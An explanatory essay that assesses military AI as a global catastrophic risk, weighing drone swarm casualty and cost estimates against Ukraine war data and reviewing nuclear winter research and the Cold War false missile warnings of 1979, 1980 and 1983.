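# Military AI as a global catastrophic risk, judged by nuclear precedents

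## The 2023 chapter and what it counts as a global catastrophe

Military artificial intelligence is any use of AI by armed forces, from planning supplies and sorting intelligence to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Most public debate about military AI is about whether it is legal or moral to let these weapons decide to kill a person. A smaller body of research is about whether military AI could cause, or help cause, a disaster that kills millions of people across many parts of the world. Researchers call dangers of that size global catastrophic risks, and nuclear war is the oldest example they study.

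*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) is the tenth chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, a collection that Open Book Publishers brought out in August 2023. All three worked with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Matthijs Maas holds a doctorate in law, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci had spent six years in nuclear policy, and Di Cooke works on technology policy. Before the book appeared, they posted a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who study such risks, and explained that it condensed a larger research project. The chapter surveys and assesses other people's arguments and estimates and presents no new data.

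Maas and colleagues had found little work on whether the military AI that already exists, or soon will, could itself be a catastrophic risk, and they wanted to fill that gap. Researchers on catastrophic risk had written a great deal about AI, but mostly about future systems with general abilities that match or exceed a human's, which somebody might build outside the military. They had also written about military technology, but mostly to draw lessons from it. They studied the atomic bomb, for instance, to learn whether scientists can keep dangerous knowledge secret, or whether arms control could work for AI.

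### One million deaths, in several regions

Answering that requires a threshold for what counts as a global catastrophe, and the field has not agreed on one. In an early and influential definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković said that a disaster with 10,000 deaths, such as a major earthquake, might not qualify. One with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They left open whether disasters between those levels would count.

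Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths from one event or a series of directly connected events, over a span of minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. They drop economic loss as a criterion. They describe their figure as lying in the middle of the older range of 10,000 to 10 million deaths, although in orders of magnitude it is nearer the top.

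Where the threshold falls in that range would hardly matter for an asteroid or an engineered plague, but it matters a good deal for weapons, because several of them kill on a scale within the range. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 140,000 people and the one on Nagasaki 74,000, so neither attack would count as a global catastrophe under the 2023 definition. Nor would a drone swarm attack that killed 100,000, a death toll that writers worried about such swarms have discussed. With a threshold of 50,000 deaths, the drone attack would be deadly enough to count. With a threshold of a million, it would take ten such attacks, directly connected and spread over several regions. A reader who finds the verdict on drones too lenient may therefore be objecting more to the threshold than to anything Maas and colleagues say about drones.

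The other half of the chapter's question, signaled by the word "contributor" in the title, is whether AI could make some other weapon more likely to be used. The threshold matters less here, provided the other weapon clearly meets it, because that weapon would cause the deaths. The argument then has to establish how much AI changes the odds of its use.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

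A large nuclear war would pass the chapter's threshold for a global catastrophe, by the estimates of the people who planned one. In 1955, the US Strategic Air Command's plans would have killed about 60 million people in the Soviet Union, according to the historian David Rosenberg, whose work Maas and colleagues use. By 1962, carrying out the US war plan with the whole arsenal would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and injured at least 40 million more.

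Other documents of the period give different totals. Burr (2023) describes a 1961 report in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, expected a full-force attack to kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people. Even the smaller force that the United States kept on alert would have killed about 80 million. Including Chinese deaths, the full-force total was 212 million, but the Joint Chiefs gave the Kennedy administration another estimate of 600 million. The totals differ partly because planners counted different things. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time and later wrote about them, also gave a figure of up to 600 million, which included deaths from fallout in neutral and even allied countries. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) notes that he counted deaths up to six months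 after the attack. The National Security Archive (2007) found in declassified histories that top commanders and White House scientists had objected to the first comprehensive war plan, from 1960, as needlessly destructive.

Arsenals are far smaller today, so none of this predicts what a war would do now. But the lowest of the totals for the early 1960s is over two hundred times the threshold, and it leaves out Soviet retaliation. In the abstract of an October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon still puts possible deaths from explosions in populated areas in the hundreds of millions. Toon adds that deaths from environmental damage and the breakdown of society could be ten times more, and are much harder to predict.

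That second, larger number rests on the theory of nuclear winter. In the early 1980s, US and Soviet scientists worked out that burning cities would send up black smoke, and that some of it could reach the stratosphere, above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. The smoke would absorb sunlight and warm the air around it, which would keep it aloft for years while the ground below turned dark, cold and dry. The Reagan administration said in 1985 that it had "very little confidence" in anyone's ability to quantify these effects soon. Maas and colleagues recount that a Defense Department employee privately thought the government and its scientists "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having missed the effects of smoke.

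*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) is the newest statement of the case, and it starts from the mass of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. A war between India and Pakistan might put 5 million metric tons there, which one crop-modelling team found would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. Smaller wars of this kind could threaten 1 to 2 billion people with famine. A war between the United States and Russia might put up 150 million tons, and about 6 billion people would then starve.

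That last figure depends on how the modellers divide the food. They assume that international trade stops, people waste no food and eat half of all livestock in the first year, and the remaining animals' crop feed goes to people. Each country then gives a full ration to as many people as it can, and the modellers count everyone else as starving. Some of these assumptions are pessimistic and others optimistic, and the model leaves out the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order, which would make the famine worse. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) gives an earlier estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, but Alan Robock also worked on that study, so the two estimates are not independent.

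Almost nobody disputes the broad claim that the planet would cool if enough soot reached the stratosphere. The dispute is over whether enough would get there, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, shows that it has divided scientists by institution for forty years. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects that interest plays a part, because the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible, and that strategy is hard to defend if a first strike would starve the attacker's own population. Ross also grants that neither side has been politically neutral and that some of the criticism is sound. Where the scientists work does not settle how much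 soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere.

Congress asked for a fresh assessment, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee that wrote it proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It criticised earlier work for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, or the use of an entire arsenal when about half is likelier. It then traced the effects of a detonation through fire, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. The fires and their emissions are among the most uncertain steps. Nobody knows well how much there is to burn in a modern city, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much of the smoke rain would remove. The committee ran no models itself, did not estimate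 the outcome of any of its scenarios, and left out radioactive fallout because Congress had not asked about it.

Both camps can accept such a report. Robock and colleagues write that it echoes the 1980s understanding that smoke in the stratosphere would bring on a nuclear winter. Ross reads it as finding that too much remains uncertain to say what a given war would do. Ross's reading is closer to what the committee wrote, because smoke reaching the stratosphere is what is in dispute, and Robock and colleagues also name the behaviour of fuel and fire as a key unknown. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027, in the first UN study of its kind since 1988.

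How much the dispute over soot matters for the one-million test depends on the size of the war. An exchange between the United States and Russia would pass on deaths from blast and burns alone. A war confined to South Asia could also kill millions of people, but nearly all the immediate deaths would fall in one region, and the 2023 definition requires several. Other long-range effects look too small to make up the difference. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation (2026)* puts the extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia after such a war in the thousands. On a strict reading, then, a regional nuclear war counts as a global catastrophe only if the famine models are roughly right. Maas and colleagues acknowledge the dissent over nuclear winter but do not draw this conclusion from their own definition.

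### Nuclear command and the ways a war could start

If nuclear weapons cause the deaths, AI matters through its effect on how people decide whether to fire them. Nuclear command and control (often abbreviated NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications) consists of the people and the warning, communication and weapon systems that order and carry out nuclear strikes and prevent unauthorised ones.

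A satellite or an early-warning radar picks up what may be a missile launch. The sensor's operators pass the signal to a command centre, where analysts compare it with data from other sensors and with intelligence about the other side's intentions. If they cannot dismiss it, they alert whoever has the authority to use nuclear weapons, in many countries the head of government or of state. That person, perhaps with a few advisers on the line, decides whether to respond. An order then travels over protected links to the crews in launch control centres, submarines or aircraft, who check that it is genuine and carry it out. At each stage a person can stop the process, but that person knows only what the previous stage has passed on. To respond before the missiles land, everyone involved has to finish within the missiles' flight time, which is about half an hour for an intercontinental missile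 and less for one fired from a submarine nearby.

Countries differ in how much they separate nuclear from conventional operations. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons at sea, and its command system supports no conventional operations. China has land- and sea-based forces that serve both purposes, so an attack meant only to damage its conventional capabilities could look like an attack on its nuclear ones.

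Maas and colleagues sort the routes to nuclear war with a typology from James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy. Escalation is *intentional* when a state knowingly escalates to gain an advantage. For example, a government might become convinced that it has located all of its rival's missile submarines and strike first while it can. The other types are all unintentional. In *inadvertent* escalation, someone makes a deliberate decision based on wrong information, as when a president orders a launch because radar shows missiles that do not exist. *Accidental* escalation involves no deliberate and properly informed decision, only a combination of human and machine failures. A software fault might make an exercise message look like a real order, and a tired crew might skip the check that would have caught it. In *catalytic* escalation, a third party triggers the conflict. Hackers in one country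 might plant signs of an attack in a second country's warning network, hoping that the second country will fire on a third.

The types overlap more than the list suggests. The president who believes the hackers' planted evidence is also making a deliberate decision based on wrong information, so the launch is both catalytic and inadvertent. Maas and colleagues quote Johnson's general definition of unintentional escalation as crossing a threshold that seems harmless to oneself but significant to the adversary. That definition fits a conventional raid that happens to hit a nuclear command post much better than it fits a nuclear launch on a false alarm, because nobody thinks a nuclear launch is harmless. The labels are most useful for working out whether a safeguard would have to address the leader's decisions, the machinery, or interference by outsiders.

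Maas and colleagues think that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely in the near term to cause a catastrophe large enough to meet their definition, mainly because of what the weapons cost and how many industry can make. They think AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons has significantly more potential to do so, and they set out six ways it could make nuclear war more likely. This second conclusion relies on the belief that nuclear command systems can fail despite careful design, which they support very briefly. They write that many Cold War close calls show well-designed systems failing because of accidents and human error, but they describe no individual false warning, in which an early-warning system reports an attack that is not happening. For the events themselves, they cite two books, *The Limits of Safety* by the political scientist Scott Sagan and *Command and Control* by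 the journalist Eric Schlosser.

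## Whether drone swarms could kill a million people

Maas and colleagues examine the two scenarios that dominate the debate over autonomous weapons as a global catastrophic risk. In one, terrorists buy, build or hack into a large fleet of armed drones and use it for mass murder. In the other, a state commits mass murder with an arsenal built for war. In both, the drones would form a swarm, a large group that coordinates its own movements so that a few people can direct it. The usual picture comes from two films by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on such weapons. The films show "slaughterbots", tiny drones that find a person and kill them with a small explosive charge.

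Turchin and Denkenberger argued in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that larger and larger swarms would become feasible as drones got cheaper. Maas and colleagues accept that terrorists might kill a great many people this way, but think it unlikely that a terrorist group could do so on a global scale, or prepare to without being noticed. The precedents are small. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* mentions an attack on a Russian base in Syria in which 31 homemade drones, costing about $200 each, did millions of dollars of damage. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on global risks, cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. A million deaths would be 20,000 times that threshold.

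Most of the argument is about states because they have factories and budgets. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a large enough swarm could cause a global catastrophe, either deliberately or through a command error, though they thought widespread instability was more likely. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated what such a swarm would cost.

### Aguirre's estimate

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) estimates that killing 100,000 people with drones might cost $40 million. It assumes that each drone might cost $100 to mass-produce and that half of them might succeed, each killing one person, which comes to $200 per death. Getting the drones to their targets might double that to $400. Maas and colleagues report the estimate as 100,000 casualties, a word that normally includes the wounded, but Aguirre was counting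 deaths. On the same assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million.

Maas and colleagues first compare that price with the price of nuclear weapons. They put a US B61 nuclear bomb at $4.9 million, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads at $48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead at between $18 million and $53 million. They conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. Aguirre reached a different answer by including the billions it takes to develop a first nuclear weapon. Both can be right, because the United States paid for its nuclear programme long ago, while a state starting from nothing would have to pay for one and also obtain fissile material, which is much harder to get than drone parts.

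They also doubt that anyone could obtain enough drones. In 2019 the defence information company Janes forecast that the world would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Two million attack drones would be a thousand times that forecast. Very small drones might be easier to mass-produce, but limits on power, range and payload would probably leave them fit only for reconnaissance. States that want to kill on this scale already have the means. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thinks swarms could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki but probably not most larger nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues infer that militaries might add swarms to their existing deterrents without replacing any.

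They concede that converting commercial factories to weapons production could make a global catastrophe possible, since people bought about five million consumer drones in 2020. A state that expected to fight a military equal might expand production quickly. The US Navy was already discussing defences against "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Each drone could also carry a weapon that kills many people, although the supply of those weapons would then limit the size of the attack.

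Prices might fall too. On this point they cite Turchin's suggestion that a drone would have to cost less than $1, but Turchin was asking what it would take to kill everyone on Earth. Even at $30 each, drones that never missed would cost $300 billion for that purpose, and Turchin assumed that no superpower would pay more than $100 billion. Drones costing $100 each would be cheap enough to kill a million people if Aguirre's other assumptions held.

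### Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

The war in Ukraine has since tested the objection about supply. Just Security, a law and policy site, estimates that Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a headset showing live video from the drone's camera, often straight into the target. In 2025 Ukraine built about 2,000 of them every six hours, which is as many attack drones as Janes forecast for the whole world over a decade. The comparison is a little unfair because Janes was probably counting larger, reusable aircraft, but an FPV drone at $300 to $400 is much closer to what Aguirre had in mind.

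Ukraine made 800,000 drones of all types in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The same article puts US production at only 100,000 combat drones a year, which suggests that the war drove Ukraine's expansion more than wealth or technical skill did.

Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and wanted to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, told RBC-Ukraine in November that the country would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone that year (*Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026). Independent analysts cited by TechRadar expected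 only 5 or 6 million drones of all kinds. Ukrainian officials are asking allies to pay for more production lines, so the lower estimate deserves some weight.

The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, estimates that Russia made about 2 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukraine's top commander says Moscow plans to make 7.3 million in 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). Even on the low estimates, Russia and Ukraine each now make at least as many drones in a year as would be needed to kill a million people under Aguirre's assumptions.

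### How many drones it takes to kill one person

Those assumptions greatly overestimate how deadly drones are, at least against soldiers. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, attributes 70–80% of Russian casualties to drones but estimates that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, largely because of armour and jamming. The resulting success rate of 20–40% is not so far below Aguirre's 50%, but it is a poor measure of deaths because the target is often a truck, a gun or another drone.

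Comparing all the drones with all the people they hit is more useful. Ukraine expected its forces to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, 2025). *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (Kyiv Post, 2026) reports that drone pilots made 819,737 successful strikes confirmed on video that year and killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers. That is one casualty for every 12 or 13 drones. *Ukraine's drone forces report record 806 Russian troops hit in one day* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that 295 of the 806, or 37%, were killed. If that day was typical, each death took about 34 drones.

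| Basis of the estimate | Drones for a million deaths | Cost, doubled for delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: half of all drones kill someone, $100 each | 2 million | $400 million |
| OSW: 20–40% of strikes succeed and each kills someone, $300–400 each | 2.5–5 million | $1.5–4 billion |
| Ukraine's results for 2025, with 37% of casualties dying, $300–400 each | 34 million | $20–27 billion |

The bottom row is rough. It relies on Ukraine's own claims, some of the casualties came from heavier bomber drones, and pilots aimed many of the 3 million drones at equipment. The casualties were also soldiers who knew they were targets and had adapted. Firsov recalls Russian assault groups of 30 to 50 men early in the war and now sees groups of two to four. Civilians in an undefended city would have no jammers and wouldn't be in the habit of spreading out, so killing them would take fewer drones, though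 nobody has the evidence to say how many fewer.

Industry could supply even 34 million drones. Ukraine and Russia together would build that many in two to three years at the rates estimated and planned for 2026. The objection about supply therefore fails, except that any state other than China would probably need China to keep selling drones or parts to build a fleet of this size. In 2024, 98% of the lightest drones that Ukraine imported came from China, and Ukraine's own manufacturers depend on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. OSW thinks a general embargo is unlikely.

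The objection about cost has grown stronger. Aguirre estimates that a 100-kiloton warhead would kill 200,000 people in San Francisco. At that rate, two Minuteman missiles carrying six warheads in total could kill a million people for $97 million, while killing as many with drones would cost $20 billion or more. A large state could afford the drones, since *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that Ukraine signed $7.5 billion of drone contracts in the first half of 2026. A state with nuclear weapons would have little reason to buy drones for this purpose, but the cost argument is much weaker for a state without nuclear weapons. Aguirre adds that any state might prefer drones because they would leave the territory largely intact for whoever wanted to seize it.

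### Range, defences and pilots

Reaching distant targets is a harder problem than producing enough drones. Ukraine's drone units aim to stop all enemy activity in a zone 10 to 15 kilometres deep, but a global catastrophe has to span several regions of the world. Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres are a separate product, and in August 2026 Ukraine was making about 300 of them a day and hoped to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

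The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 long-range drones, at up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through, as Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reports. That comes to as much as $1.2 million for each drone that arrives, so doubling the price of a $100 drone looks like a very low allowance for long-distance delivery.

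Russia's long-range Shahed drones also miss more often than they hit, but estimates of their hit rate vary widely. Unnamed sources told RBC-Ukraine (*More effective than Shaheds*, 2026) that only 3–5% hit their targets. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* puts the rate that month at 17% of all launches, and 28% of the drones meant to strike something. It also found that the rate fell to about 5% in some of the largest and deepest attacks, and reached 40–50% on days with 100 to 200 drones. The effects of size and distance are hard to separate, but large numbers have not reliably overwhelmed the defences. Turchin made it a condition of catastrophe that defences lag behind, but defenders can mass-produce drones too. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones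 a day, and in February these accounted for 70% of the Shaheds brought down around Kyiv, according to Just Security.

The war is a poor test of autonomy because people were still flying most of the drones. OSW found that, as of October 2025, software could follow a target and steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, but a human operator decided whether to strike. Poor video and imperfect recognition software were holding back wider use. Russia had instead kept the pilot in control and made its drones immune to jamming by connecting them to the pilot with a fibre-optic cable. Aguirre considers slaughterbots weapons of mass destruction because they let one person kill many without commanding an army. FPV drones that each need a pilot do not meet that test, however many a country builds.

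Full autonomy would remove the need for pilots and for a radio link that the enemy can jam. By one estimate, jamming stopped up to 75% of the drones both sides used in 2024. Ukraine had begun testing drones that find and attack vehicles on their own, and OSW expected commanders to soon let drones decide whether to strike. The success rates from 2025 may therefore soon be out of date.

Drones have killed very large numbers of people without operating in swarms. Hodunova reports a further 193,500 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded between January and mid-July 2026. If 37% of the casualties since the start of 2025 died, drones killed about 160,000 Russian soldiers in a year and a half. The chapter's definition allows the deaths to be spread over several years, so a longer war fought this way in several parts of the world could kill more than a million people. That would be an ordinary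 war fought with many drones, which is quite different from the sudden mass attack in either scenario.

### Other weapons, infrastructure and repression

Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have suggested that swarms could carry chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The death toll would then depend mainly on the agent used, so the number of drones would be a poor measure of the risk. Maas and colleagues think such an attack might still be unlikely to reach a global scale, but they consider the research too preliminary for a firm answer.

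Attacks on critical infrastructure could kill indirectly, by cutting off food, power or trade. Armed groups in Yemen's war have already used drones against oil pipelines and airports, and damage to a nuclear power plant or a major shipping canal would have effects well beyond one country. Maas and colleagues point out that such attacks don't seem to require autonomous weapons, and they doubt that the attacks would cause a million deaths. Ukraine's campaign against Russian refineries somewhat supports this doubt, because Russia has repaired them fairly easily.

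The evidence from Ukraine does least to rule out the use of drones for mass repression or genocide. A government attacking its own people would face no air defences and little jamming, and it could launch from nearby. Aguirre fears that weapons able to pick out an ethnic group or a uniform would also ease the qualms that hold people back from mass killing. Precise aim does not in itself protect civilians. Russian drone pilots can see on live video whom they are about to hit, yet they have struck civilians so often that the practice is known as "human safari", according to the Institute for the Study of War. A million deaths inside one country would still not meet the 2023 definition.

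## False missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Maas and colleagues base their nuclear argument partly on Cold War events that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Three false warnings, two from American computers and one from Soviet satellites, show how warning systems fail.

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars to track the missile itself a few minutes later. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a backup in Maryland. Those three also received data directly from the satellites and from the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, but they relied on NORAD for everything else.

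When a signal needed explaining, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and started measures to protect US forces. A third kind would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

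| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January–June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

Officers were considering a possible threat to North America nearly twice a week. Two of the four threat assessment conferences had causes outside the system. A radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile, and a Soviet training launch seemed to point towards the United States. Computer failures caused the other two conferences. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own equipment, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year.

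### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that it looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, and that its appearance in four places seemed to rule out a local fault. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, although its officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

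NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulation crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. Nobody discovered how the simulation reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had not reproduced the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, records that NORAD later got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

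Sources disagree about the date of the most famous story about these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. from a military assistant, William Odom, who reported first 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) and *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright 2016) put them on 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington and Odom wrote that he had listened to the conference call.

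### The faulty chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In mid-1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so the command posts saw different numbers at different times. NORAD's own officers saw nothing wrong because they had no display of the messages they were sending.

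On 28 May 1980, false numbers appeared for a few seconds at two command posts, and nobody called a conference. The serious alarm came six days later. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed this sequence from official records that disagree in places.

| Washington time, 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
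| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
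| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point a screen, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that staff at every command post recognised the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays differed between posts. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The senators say the 2:49 conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but it also sent the Pacific aircraft into the air. Podvig finds this hard to justify and suggests that the officers' checklists needed an option for not trusting the display at all.

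NORAD then put its computers back in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the fault returned, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

The repairs covered the chip and the whole path of the message. According to GAO, NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. It also added a display of what the other command posts were receiving. NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning, and ordinary test messages with no field for missiles replaced the old line checks. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. GAO thought these changes should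 prevent the same failures from recurring, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

No equipment had failed in the Soviet case. The Soviet Union's new Oko satellites watched American missile fields at a low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, one satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over Montana probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like missile exhaust. The system reported one launch, then four more.

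Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre that had to validate such warnings. He judged the report false because he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also had reason to distrust the satellites, because his regular job was to refine Oko's software and the system had entered service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* points out, but they could only have detected real missiles about 15 minutes after the satellites did, so Petrov had to decide before they could confirm or rule out an attack.

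None of these accounts mentions Soviet forces being put on alert. The General Staff may have received the warnings automatically, since its officers seem to have been phoning Petrov for information. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight could not cause false warnings from both angles at once.

### What a second sensor is worth

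An illustrative calculation shows why that second angle mattered. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100 million days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its warnings would be real.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in the 100 million days, and both will detect about 98 of the attacks. A warning from both is then about 99% likely to be real. But if the second sensor also gives a false alarm in one of every 100 cases where the first does, both will be wrong on about 100 days, and a warning from both is only about 50% likely to be real.

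The four matching screens in November 1979 did little to confirm the warning because they all showed data from NORAD. The direct feeds from satellites and radars did provide a check, because the fault at NORAD could not affect them.

The likelihood that a warning is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If the chance of attack that day were one in a thousand, as leaders might believe in a severe crisis, a warning from a single sensor would be about 91% likely to be real. William Perry, a former defense secretary whom Wright quotes, asked what would have happened if the computers had failed during the Cuban Missile Crisis. On these numbers, officers with the same evidence in such a crisis could reasonably have concluded that the warning was real.

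### Normal accidents

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan explained the American failures with a theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. He called a serious failure in such a system a "normal accident" because it should be expected sooner or later, however careful the operators are. Extra safeguards can even make the system less safe, since each one adds parts and connections that can fail.

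All three American false warnings arose from testing or troubleshooting. The 1979 warning came from a test of new software, the one on 3 June 1980 from a message meant to check the communication lines, and the one on 6 June from an attempt to find the fault behind the 3 June warning. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that officials were reluctant to learn from these incidents and blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the system's design was at fault.

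The theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and an incident that ends safely can count either as a near-disaster or as proof that the safeguards work. It also explains a false warning better than it would explain a war. A false number reached the screens in seconds, but Hart and Goldwater stress that many more steps, all under senior civilian and military control, lay between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack.

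In a 2019 article on arms control, Maas applied the theory to AI and argued that many military uses of AI would remain prone to normal accidents, and that promises of "meaningful human control" were therefore largely inadequate. In the 2023 chapter, Maas and colleagues also warn that putting AI into more defence systems creates new points at which equipment or operators can fail, and that any AI system is prone to design flaws, unexpected behaviour and deliberate attack.

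### AI in early warning

AI might also prevent false warnings. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspicious heat signal with those of known launches, or detect a malfunctioning sensor.

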